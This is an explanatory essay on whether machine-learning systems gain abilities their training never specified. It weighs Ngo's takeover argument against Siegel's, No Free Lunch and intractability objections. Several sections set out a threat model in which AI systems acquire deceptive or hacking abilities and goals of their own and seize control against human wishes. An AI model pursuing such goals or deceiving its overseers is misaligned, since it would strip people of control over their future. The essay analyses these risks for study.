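# Can AI systems gain abilities their training never specified, and could that lead to an AI takeover?

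## What does it mean for an ability to go beyond the training objective?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Such a program, called a model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower a quantity such as prediction error or raise one such as reward. The people who build the system choose this quantity, which is called the training objective.

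A training objective is usually narrow, such as sorting photographs, predicting the next word or winning at Go. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting abilities can extend beyond that objective. Some, including the machine-learning consultant Eric Siegel, argue that a system can only become good at what its objective and the answers it is trained on define, so it can never become general enough to threaten human control. Others argue that narrow objectives already produce broad abilities nobody asked for, and that a system with enough of them could take control away from people. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use words like "specified", "general" and "ability" differently.

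### Where the error signal comes from

Training runs in a loop. The model receives an input and produces an output, a formula turns the output into a score, and an algorithm (for neural networks, gradient descent) slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. The main kinds of training differ in where the score comes from.

*Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) defines supervised learning as learning to predict by example. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer, or label, such as the word "bedroom". Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average of L(f_θ(x), y), where f_θ(x) is the model's answer and L measures how far that answer is from the label.

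Self-supervised learning uses the same formula but takes y from the data itself. Engineers hide part of each example and score the model on how well it predicts that part. The hidden part can be a patch of an image or, for language models, the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nobody has to write labels, so the training set can be enormous.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, and a program, a person or another model grades the result with a number, called the reward, rather than comparing it with a correct answer. Training then makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. The developer decides what counts as success but doesn't specify how to achieve it. For example, a Go program that receives a reward for winning doesn't learn directly which of its moves won the game.

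Developers usually train a modern chatbot in all of these ways. They first produce a base model through self-supervised training on text, then train it further on example conversations and on rewards.

Training scores a system's output, whatever the source of the score, and then adjusts the internal parts that produced that output. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this as giving a system a feedback signal and adjusting the whole system in response, so that gradient descent shapes all the parts to work together. The score doesn't specify what those parts should be, so training can produce abilities that no one specified.

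### Three senses of "specified"

An ability can be specified in three senses. Most directly, the objective may score it. More loosely, the labels or data may contain what is needed to learn it, whether or not anything scores its use. Or the developer may only have intended it, choosing the data and objective in the hope that the model would learn it. An old experiment on image classifiers shows that an ability can be specified in one of these senses but not another.

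In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a convolutional neural network, the standard design for images at the time. It had been trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled as one of 205 scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". No label marked a bed or a painting. The network chose the right scene for half of its test photographs.

To find out what the network relied on, the team took photographs it had classified correctly and deleted them piece by piece, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the score least, until the classification failed. The remaining image still included the bed in 87% of bedroom photographs and the bookcase in 96% of bookshop photographs. The team then collected the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each of the network's individual units (artificial neurons) and asked crowd workers to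 name the common theme. In a late layer of 256 units, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp. The researchers could locate an object by checking where in the picture such a unit was active, using the same pass through the network that classified the scene.

So neither this network's objective nor its labels included lamp detection, though its training photographs of rooms were full of lamps. The ability was a by-product of training the network for another purpose. Engineers can also intend a use that the training objective doesn't cover. Zhou and colleagues note that engineers had reused the internal features of a different network, whose labels covered 1,000 object categories, to find objects in a separate dataset. The original objective had never scored that use. From here on, an *unspecified ability* is something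 a system can do that neither its objective nor its labels name as a task, whether or not anyone intended it.

Both camps can find support in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues asked why some objects got detectors and others did not. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a reference set of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how useful it was for telling scenes apart. The network had acquired abilities beyond its labels, but mostly ones that served the task it was scored on, and the researchers expect only objects that are informative for scene recognition to emerge. Of the 256 units, 115 matched no object.

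Training may not have produced all of these detectors. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 out of 1,000 object classes in networks with random parameters and no training, so architecture alone produces some selectivity. But architecture cannot explain all of the selectivity here. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, and the one whose training set was rich in animals had 15 units for dogs, while the one trained on scenes had units for buildings and lamps. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later found that object classes learned by a scene classifier play crucial roles in its classifications, which suggests that the network uses its detectors.

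### New examples, new conditions, new tasks

*Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The word covers very different distances.

The shortest step beyond training is to new examples of the same task, such as a photograph of a bedroom that the network has never processed. A network cannot succeed on these by recalling memorised answers. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Trying here requires no inner will and can be tested: the model's output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a model really adds 23 and 34, its answer changes when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model that had only stored the answer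 to the original sum would fail this test. Harding and Sharadin cite GPT-4, which had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

A longer step is to do the same task under new conditions, where the data come from a different source or lack some regularity that used to help. Google's language model BERT did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. According to Harding and Sharadin, McCoy and colleagues traced much of that success to three shortcuts, one of which was to treat a conclusion as valid whenever it shared enough words with the premises. Performance dropped on sentences built to defeat the shortcuts. Ordinary test scores may not reveal such weaknesses. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes 100 versions of BERT trained to judge the sentiment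 of Amazon reviews. All 100 had similar accuracy on the kind of review they had trained on, but additional tests of particular skills gave a strong signal of how well they would do in other domains.

A system can also generalise to new tasks, where it does a different kind of thing, as when a scene classifier locates lamps. The boundary between new tasks and new conditions is blurry. Success slightly beyond training is weak evidence of success far beyond it, so "these systems generalise" means little without specifying how far. The claim that matters for takeover is about generalisation far beyond training. *General ability* is competence at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, with little or no task-specific training.

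### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system may be able to do something but rarely do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. The system produces poor or unfair allocations even though it could produce the best ones, and testing its skill more thoroughly would not expose the problem.

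Their mathematics shows why the two need separate measurement. For a capability, the usual model of success is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

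Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Too little or too much of the tendency causes failure. Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, even though both may be able to work out that the second option pays most on average. When the team used prompts to push six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

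A goal, in the sense that matters for takeover, is a result that a system steers towards across changing circumstances, adjusting its behaviour when something gets in the way. The training objective grades behaviour during training but does not fix what the system will pursue afterwards. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) recommends thinking of objective functions as tools that shape a system's motivations and cognition, not as specifications of the goals its developers want. If he is right, goals can go unspecified just as abilities can, but a system with very broad abilities could still pursue only what its developers meant it to.

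### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

Ngo's report also contrasts two approaches, and much of the later argument relies on this contrast. Under what he calls the task-based approach, a system does well at many tasks because people have optimised it for each one. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system can use what it learned elsewhere to take on a new task with little or no training for it.

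Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is powerful and general, but people had to design a separate way of applying it to each job. Similarly, an ordinary computer can process almost anything, but somebody has to write each piece of software. He also counted the reinforcement learning systems of the time as task-based. They played StarCraft, Dota or Go very well after long experience of that particular game. His contrasting example was OpenAI's GPT-2, which trained on predicting the next word and then, by his account, achieved state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks without training specific to them.

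Ngo's second example is people. Evolution and childhood "trained" humans on tasks quite unlike most adult jobs, and adults manage those jobs by reusing skills such as abstraction and communication. This shows that general ability can arise from training on other tasks, but not that gradient descent will produce it. Ngo grants that AI development and human evolution are not fully analogous.

Ngo treats the task-based and generalisation-based approaches as ends of a spectrum, and the choice between them matters less to how powerful AI becomes than one might expect. He cites Eric Drexler, who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*, as arguing that the task-based approach will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo doubts this. Even if Drexler is right, though, people using that approach would choose which abilities to build, one task at a time. With generalisation,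 a developer may find out what a system can do only after training it. In the interview with Filan, Ngo gave a reason to expect pressure towards generalisation. A system can handle a narrow domain by memorising rules of thumb, but a wide range of environments, long tasks or scarce data require a system that gets "more out of less".

### From unspecified abilities to takeover

An *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. The term does not cover a serious accident that people can repair, or work that people willingly hand to machines and can take back.

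Ngo argues for a significant chance of such an outcome, absent a concerted effort to prevent it, from four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. The argument from unspecified abilities starts further back, with what training produces, and also needs four claims:

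1. Training gives systems abilities that neither the objective nor the labels name.
2. Those abilities add up to general ability.
3. They include dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, and may serve goals that nobody intended.
4. Nothing else prevents a takeover: no safeguard, practical obstacle or human response is enough to stop it.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. The scene classifier has abilities its training never specified, but it is nowhere near general. A general system could still lack the particular skills that would make it dangerous, or have them and use them only as its developers intended. A system with dangerous skills and a goal of its own could still be defeated by people who notice in time and have good tools, including other AI systems.

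Most of these are also matters of degree. AI Impacts, a research group that has made a similar argument about superhuman AI, cautions that whether the argument succeeds depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals diverge from human ones, how much smarter it is than its opponents and how easily it can cause destruction. The group adds that the AI should be compared with humans equipped with state-of-the-art technology.

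## Why do some say machine learning cannot become general?

Several writers accept that training has useful by-products but deny that these could ever amount to general ability. Eric Siegel bases his argument on the data that training needs, while others base theirs on theorems about what any learning procedure can achieve. A *bounded-capability argument* is any argument that the training method limits a system's abilities in a way that rules out general ability. If one of these arguments succeeded, it would matter much less whether trained systems have dangerous skills or goals of their own.

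### No labels for common sense

Siegel set out his argument in 2019, in an article adapted from an episode of his web series, *The Dr. Data Show*. Much of the article is comedy, but the argument under the jokes is orderly:

1. Machine learning improves at a task only when it has labelled examples of that task, because comparing outputs with labels is how training detects an improvement.
2. Labelled examples exist only for tasks that people can define precisely.
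3. General competence, including common sense and ordinary conversation, is not a precisely defined task, so no labelled examples of it exist.
4. Progress in machine learning is therefore progress on separate, well-defined tasks and does not lead towards general competence.
5. Fears of an AI takeover assume that it does lead there, so the "robot apocalypse" is a ghost story.

Siegel's examples relied on labelled data. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, learned from 25,000 questions from earlier programmes, each with its correct answer. Its engineers reduced every question to yes-or-no predictions about whether a candidate answer was correct, and Watson tried thousands of candidates until it could confidently predict yes for one. Google Translate could draw on a huge number of texts that people had already translated. But Siegel pointed out that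 nobody has labelled data for "talking like a person", and he concluded that machine learning could not produce the talking computers of science fiction.

The argument against takeover depends mostly on premise 4. A network that goes from identifying 90% of the trucks in a set of images to identifying 95% has become better at spotting trucks, but Siegel sees no reason why such improvement should ever produce common sense. He faults Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, for drawing intelligence as a single line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and a "village idiot" to the physicist Ed Witten. If no such line exists, a machine that gets better at one task after another is not moving along it towards human intelligence.

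### How computers came to talk

Events could test the claim about conversation, and it turned out to be wrong. Chatbots now converse in ordinary English on almost any subject.

Siegel was right that no ready-made labelled dataset for "talking like a person" existed. Developers largely succeeded without one, because the labels can be taken from the text itself, and text is abundant. The researcher Kanan told the University of Rochester that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read everything a large language model trains on. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, credit this self-supervised training with the rise of the GPT models, and add that it can equal or beat supervised training even where labels are plentiful. They are sceptical of general AI, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate here.

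The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is mistaken. Training needs a label or score for the task it measures, but not for every ability that helps with that task. A scene classifier can learn to detect lamps without a lamp label, and a text predictor can learn much of conversation without a conversation label. Developers do then add example conversations and ratings of the model's replies, which are labels of a sort. But the people who provide them can recognise a good reply without being able to define one, which counts against premise 2.

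Siegel also wrote that nobody can work with language without "general common sense and reasoning". AI systems can now hold long conversations, so either they have some common sense, and machine learning has moved towards it after all, or conversation requires less than he thought. Either possibility weakens the 2019 argument, although fluent conversation is still far short of general competence.

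Siegel describes the technology quite differently in two later articles, both published in Machine Learning Times in 2026. In *The AI Paradox*, he calls generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "so seemingly humanlike" and its capabilities unprecedented. In *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he mentions in passing that large language models learn by self-supervision from massive amounts of data. Neither article returns to the claim about labels.

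A weaker version of premise 1 still holds. Training needs some signal that separates better from worse, or the algorithm has no basis for adjusting the parameters. Where that signal is slow or expensive to get, improvement should be harder. Siegel's 2026 examples of hard-to-test tasks, running a large company for years and fully educating a child, are also hard to train for directly, because a single attempt takes years and nobody can score millions of them. A system might still become good at such tasks by reusing what it learned on tasks that can be scored quickly. Whether it does depends on how well that learning generalises, which can't be determined from the supply of labels.

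### From labels to autonomy

Siegel has since argued on other grounds. In *The Great AI Myth* (Machine Learning Times, 2024), written after ChatGPT's release, he disputes the belief that every improvement in machine learning is a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do any intellectual task people can. He calls this belief the intelligence spectrum fallacy. He quotes a comparison, credited by Daniel Leufer and others to Gary Marcus, that likens incremental progress on narrow tasks to trying to build a ladder to the moon.

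This is a fair objection to anyone who treats progress by itself as proof that AGI is near. But it is weaker than his 2019 position, which gave a reason why machine learning could not lead to general competence. Without the premise about labels, his argument is mainly that nobody has shown that machine learning does lead to it.

By 2026 he had adopted a different measure. In the article on the AI paradox, he argues that intelligence is subjective and that any test of it covers only a narrow skill. He proposes measuring a system's autonomy instead, meaning how much work it can do without a person checking. Generative AI is more humanlike than older predictive software but often less autonomous, which is the paradox of the title. Banks let predictive software allow or refuse card payments instantly, and websites let it choose which advertisements to show, with nobody reviewing each decision.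 Marketing copy or computer code from a generative system generally needs a person to review it.

This makes the dispute easier to settle, because researchers can measure how much supervision a system needs and track how that changes. But needing little supervision doesn't necessarily mean a system could carry out a long project by itself, which a takeover would require. A payment filter runs unsupervised because each decision is small and the bank can absorb the mistakes. A coding system could need far more checking than the filter and still be much closer to handling a long project alone.

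Siegel has also softened the wording of his conclusion. He now says AGI is not feasible "for the foreseeable future" and admits that the argument over AI hype is "a religious debate" that is not getting closer to consensus.

### Russell's reply on scales and impossibility

In October 2019, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered several such arguments in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He did not name Siegel, but two of his replies apply directly to Siegel's argument.

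One argument, which Russell takes from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, is that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions and says it is pointless to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either. Chimpanzees still survive because people allow it. A machine might exceed people in every dimension that matters, but Russell's argument requires an advantage only in the dimensions that determine who controls what.

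The other reply, from Russell, addresses the claim that superhuman AI cannot exist. He quotes a statement in a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, that superhuman robots are probably not possible, and objects that the report gave no argument for it. He asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He also thinks it is unwise to count on researchers failing when so many are working on the problem.

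The chimpanzee example seems to answer the objection about scales, but it is less effective against the rest of Siegel's case. Siegel claimed that machine learning was not on course to match a person, not that no arrangement of atoms could. He gave a reason, so Russell's complaint that sceptics offer no argument does not apply to him. The later success of language models undermined that reason.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

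Engineers may find a way around a shortage of labels, but a mathematical limit on learning would be more serious. The best-known candidate is a family of results called the No Free Lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that David Wolpert published in 1996. In that version, if every possible way of assigning one of two labels to a set of inputs is equally likely, every learner has the same average accuracy, 50%, on inputs it has not seen.

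A simple case has three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible labelling rules. If a learner sees that A and B are both labelled 1, six rules contradict this and two remain.

| Remaining rule | A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Learner that guesses 1 for C | Learner that guesses 0 for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| Only A and B are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |

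A learner that predicts that the pattern will continue is right under one rule and wrong under the other, and so is a learner that predicts that it will break. A learner that guesses 1 with probability p is right with probability p under one rule and 1 − p under the other, so its average accuracy over the two rules is ½(p + 1 − p) = ½. This is true however the learner uses the labels of A and B.

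More data doesn't help either. If there are a thousand inputs and 999 of their labels have been seen, two rules fit the data, and one labels the last input 1 while the other labels it 0. If several inputs are unseen, more rules fit, but for each unseen input, half of them give the label 1 and half give 0.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version that does not average over problems but still implies that no learner is best at everything. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

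### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. They say a definition of AGI should describe something feasible, be consistent with the word "general", and allow people to measure progress. They argue that each of the popular definitions fails at least one of these tests.

Some definitions of general intelligence require success in all computable environments. One objection is that this is infeasible because, by the No Free Lunch theorem, no single algorithm can be best at every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. Definitions that cover only what people can do avoid this problem, but Goldfeder and colleagues say that they don't describe generality,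 because people are specialists whom evolution tuned for survival in the physical world. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess by the standard of modern programs and seems good only in comparison with other people.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

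Some who say machine learning cannot become general also argue that a system that concentrates on one task should usually beat one that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks together can lower performance when they compete for the same parameters, an effect known as negative transfer. AlphaFold's advance in predicting the shapes of proteins came from training and design choices specific to that problem.

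In place of AGI they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They do not define "useful". They measure progress by how quickly the system learns a new task. They expect self-supervised learning and world models to help. A world model is an internal simulation of how an environment changes, which a system can use to plan. In his article on the proposal, Siegel called it a net positive for the field but worried that the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" would feed the same hype.

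Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is much less reassuring about takeover than it first appears. They dispute what the field should aim for and what to call it, but do not claim that their alternative would be weak. A system that could quickly learn to exceed people at any human task would come very close to general ability, whatever its designers called it.

The case for specialists also assumes a fixed budget. With equal resources, a protein specialist may well beat a generalist at protein problems. But a generalist with a thousand times the resources might not lose, and it could be dangerous without being the best at anything. Goldfeder and colleagues allow one more exception, for a system that contains its own specialists. Some large models already send each query to a subset of their parameters. A single system built that way could handle a wide range of tasks, and how it divided the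 work internally would matter little to the people using or opposing it.

### Why real problems escape the theorem

Any use of No Free Lunch is weakest in its assumption that every labelling rule is equally likely. In the three-input case, suppose the rule "all three are 1" occurs three times as often as "only A and B are 1". A learner that expects the pattern to continue is then right 75% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it averages over a different collection of problems from the one this learner faces.

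Goldblum and colleagues argue that the world is like this, and they make the idea precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. For a random string x of n bits,

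P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

where K(x) is the complexity of x and k is the number of bits saved. With k = 20, the limit is about one in 524,000. Almost everything in Wolpert's average is therefore noise that nobody can compress.

Learning and compression turn out to be closely linked. If a classifier predicts labels better than chance, someone can store the classifier once and then record only the information needed to correct its predictions, which takes less space than the full list of labels. Goldblum and colleagues express this as

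K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n

The left side is the complexity per example of the labels Y given the inputs X. CE is the classifier's average prediction error (its cross-entropy), K(p) is the complexity of the classifier p, n here is the number of examples, and c is a small constant. As the dataset grows, the space needed to store the classifier becomes negligible per example, leaving only the prediction error. So if the labels cannot be compressed, no classifier of bounded size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset. This is the paper's own version of the No Free Lunch theorem, in which the difficulty comes from random data.

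They then checked whether real data resemble random data. For most of the tabular datasets they tested, small neural networks compressed the labels to well below the size of a plain list. Image networks did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The team could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that these labels were drawn uniformly at random.

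Real data unsurprisingly have structure, but general ability also depends on whether different kinds of data share enough structure for one learner to use. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data from areas such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, laid out the columns as if they were pixels, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. Although these tables have no spatial structure, the mathematical guarantees that the team calculated from the networks' compressibility accounted for most of their accuracy on new examples. In another experiment, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and this preference was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random parameters had some preference for simple sequences.

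The experiments cover classification and number sequences, which are very different from running a laboratory or deceiving an opponent, and they don't show that any learner will become general. But they remove the theorem as a reason to think that none can, because most of the problems it averages over never come up in practice.

No Free Lunch applies to every learner, including people. Averaged over all labelling rules, a person would do no better than 50% on unseen cases, yet people have taken control of most of the planet. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the comparison and conclude that people are not general. If so, a takeover does not require generality in their sense.

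### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a program with human-like behaviour could therefore exist. But they claim to prove that no engineer could use machine learning to find such a program in any realistic amount of time.

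Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that people display in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

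Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might display in s. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. If there are four possible behaviours and one is human-like, chance is 25%, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

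Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They argue that it is *intractable*, which means that the resources it needs grow so fast that, for situations of realistic complexity, they become astronomical. The proof borrows its difficulty from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's work had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, a source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

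1. Suppose that some method M could solve AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Run M several times, test the resulting programs on fresh pairs, and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.
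5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which contradicts the earlier result, so M cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely in the next few decades, and that any systems engineers do produce are "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations. They expect such systems to look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They also argue that engineers cannot get around this by building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way to learn and combine the pieces would be a tractable way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

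### Which distribution does the proof cover?

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D has two different meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on the arbitrary pairs of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 5 produces no contradiction.

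Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Natural images also have a layered structure that random pixels lack. The proof does not account for any of this structure. Guerzhoy notes that one could replace "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" (a large collection of labelled photographs) and, with the same mathematics, "prove" that computers cannot learn to classify ImageNet, which they learned to do more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would rule out even learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

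He compares the error with a familiar one in computer science, which is to assume that a problem that is hard in general is hard in every case. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is hard in general but easy for some types of formula, such as those whose clauses contain only two terms each. To show that learning human behaviour is intractable, one has to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

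Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound because, they argue, the real engineering problem is messier than Dr. Ingenia's. Guerzhoy's objection applies here too. Perfect data make her task easier, but having to learn from an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, so her task could be easier or harder overall than the real one.

Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. Some computable functions are, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to learn from examples, such as the cryptographic functions that scramble data so that nobody can work backwards. Human behaviour would include such functions if people could carry out any algorithm, but people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the problem may become easy. If the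 data leave them out, the problem may be impossible but uninteresting, like predicting a coded message without the secret key. A repaired proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some kinds of solution over others. Image networks succeed partly because their design suits images, and some design might suit human behaviour equally well.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a design exists or that anyone will find it. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Their paper weakens the case of people who say it is, because rapid progress so far doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive.

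The theorem also does not settle the question of takeover, because Dr. Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a person might do. A chess program can beat Carlsen without choosing the moves he would choose, and a system could plan, persuade or write software very effectively while behaving nothing like a human being. Even a repaired proof would limit imitation of people from data about people, and would not directly limit a system that trains on rewards for results.

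*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that human intelligence belongs to a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough for a computer to emulate. Their argument faces a similar difficulty, because even if they are right, a machine might not need to reproduce a human mind to gain power over people.

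## How can predicting text teach abilities that no label names?

Developers can train language models on enormous amounts of data because the labels come from the text itself, but that doesn't explain why a system trained only to predict the next word can learn to add numbers, translate or write code. The way training scores each prediction explains much of how these abilities arise.

### Scoring a single prediction

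A language model's training works through a text one token at a time. At each position:

1. The model receives all the tokens up to that point.
2. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The training program looks up which token really does come next. That token is the label.
4. The program computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token.
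5. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that p would have been slightly higher.

Over a text of n tokens, training lowers the average of these losses:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is called a nat. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 1/1,000 gives 6.9.

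Suppose a web page contains the line "347 + 586 = 933", and that 933 is a single token. A model that has learned only to expect a number of about that size might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers, for a loss of about 6.9 nats. A model that can add puts nearly all its probability on 933, so its loss is close to zero. The label is just the number 933, and nobody marked the line as an addition exercise. But parameter changes that bring the model closer to adding correctly will lower the loss on this line and others like it.

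Memorising sums would also lower the loss, but much less efficiently, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and a memorised sum helps only when the same pair turns up again. Training can also reward a model for getting part of the way to an ability. A model that works out only the last digit of the answer, from 7 + 6, narrows 1,000 candidates to 100 and cuts the loss from 6.9 nats to 4.6.

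Predicting ordinary prose can also require knowledge of the world. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. To choose the councilmen, a reader needs to know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councils dislike violence. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, when asked who feared violence. Text seldom includes that question, but Arora and Goyal argue that the confusion will often make the model's predictions of nearby words worse. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that cannot resolve them has a lot of avoidable loss.

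### Why rare abilities tend to come late

Learning to add lowers the loss by 6.9 nats on a line where addition applies, but such lines are rare. If one occurs in every million tokens, the average loss per token falls by only about 0.000007 nats.

A formula that Arora and Goyal use gives a sense of how small this is. Researchers fitted it to a family of models called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

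N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No model can get its loss below 1.61, because writers can continue most sentences in several ways. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms add up to about 0.25 nats, which is the avoidable loss. Learning addition would remove about 0.003% of that, too little to notice in the average loss.

Gradient descent follows the average, so common errors have more influence on the parameters than rare ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out the consequences for a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each task needs several internal features, and each feature has a utility,

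u = π × λ

where π is how often the task appears in the data and λ is how much of the task's error the feature removes. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks these belong to. Suppose one task makes up 10% of the data and another 0.25%, and the features of each remove error in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The sixth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.1/36, or 0.0028, while the most important feature of the rare task has only 0.0025. The network will refine the common task six times over before it has room to start on the rare one.

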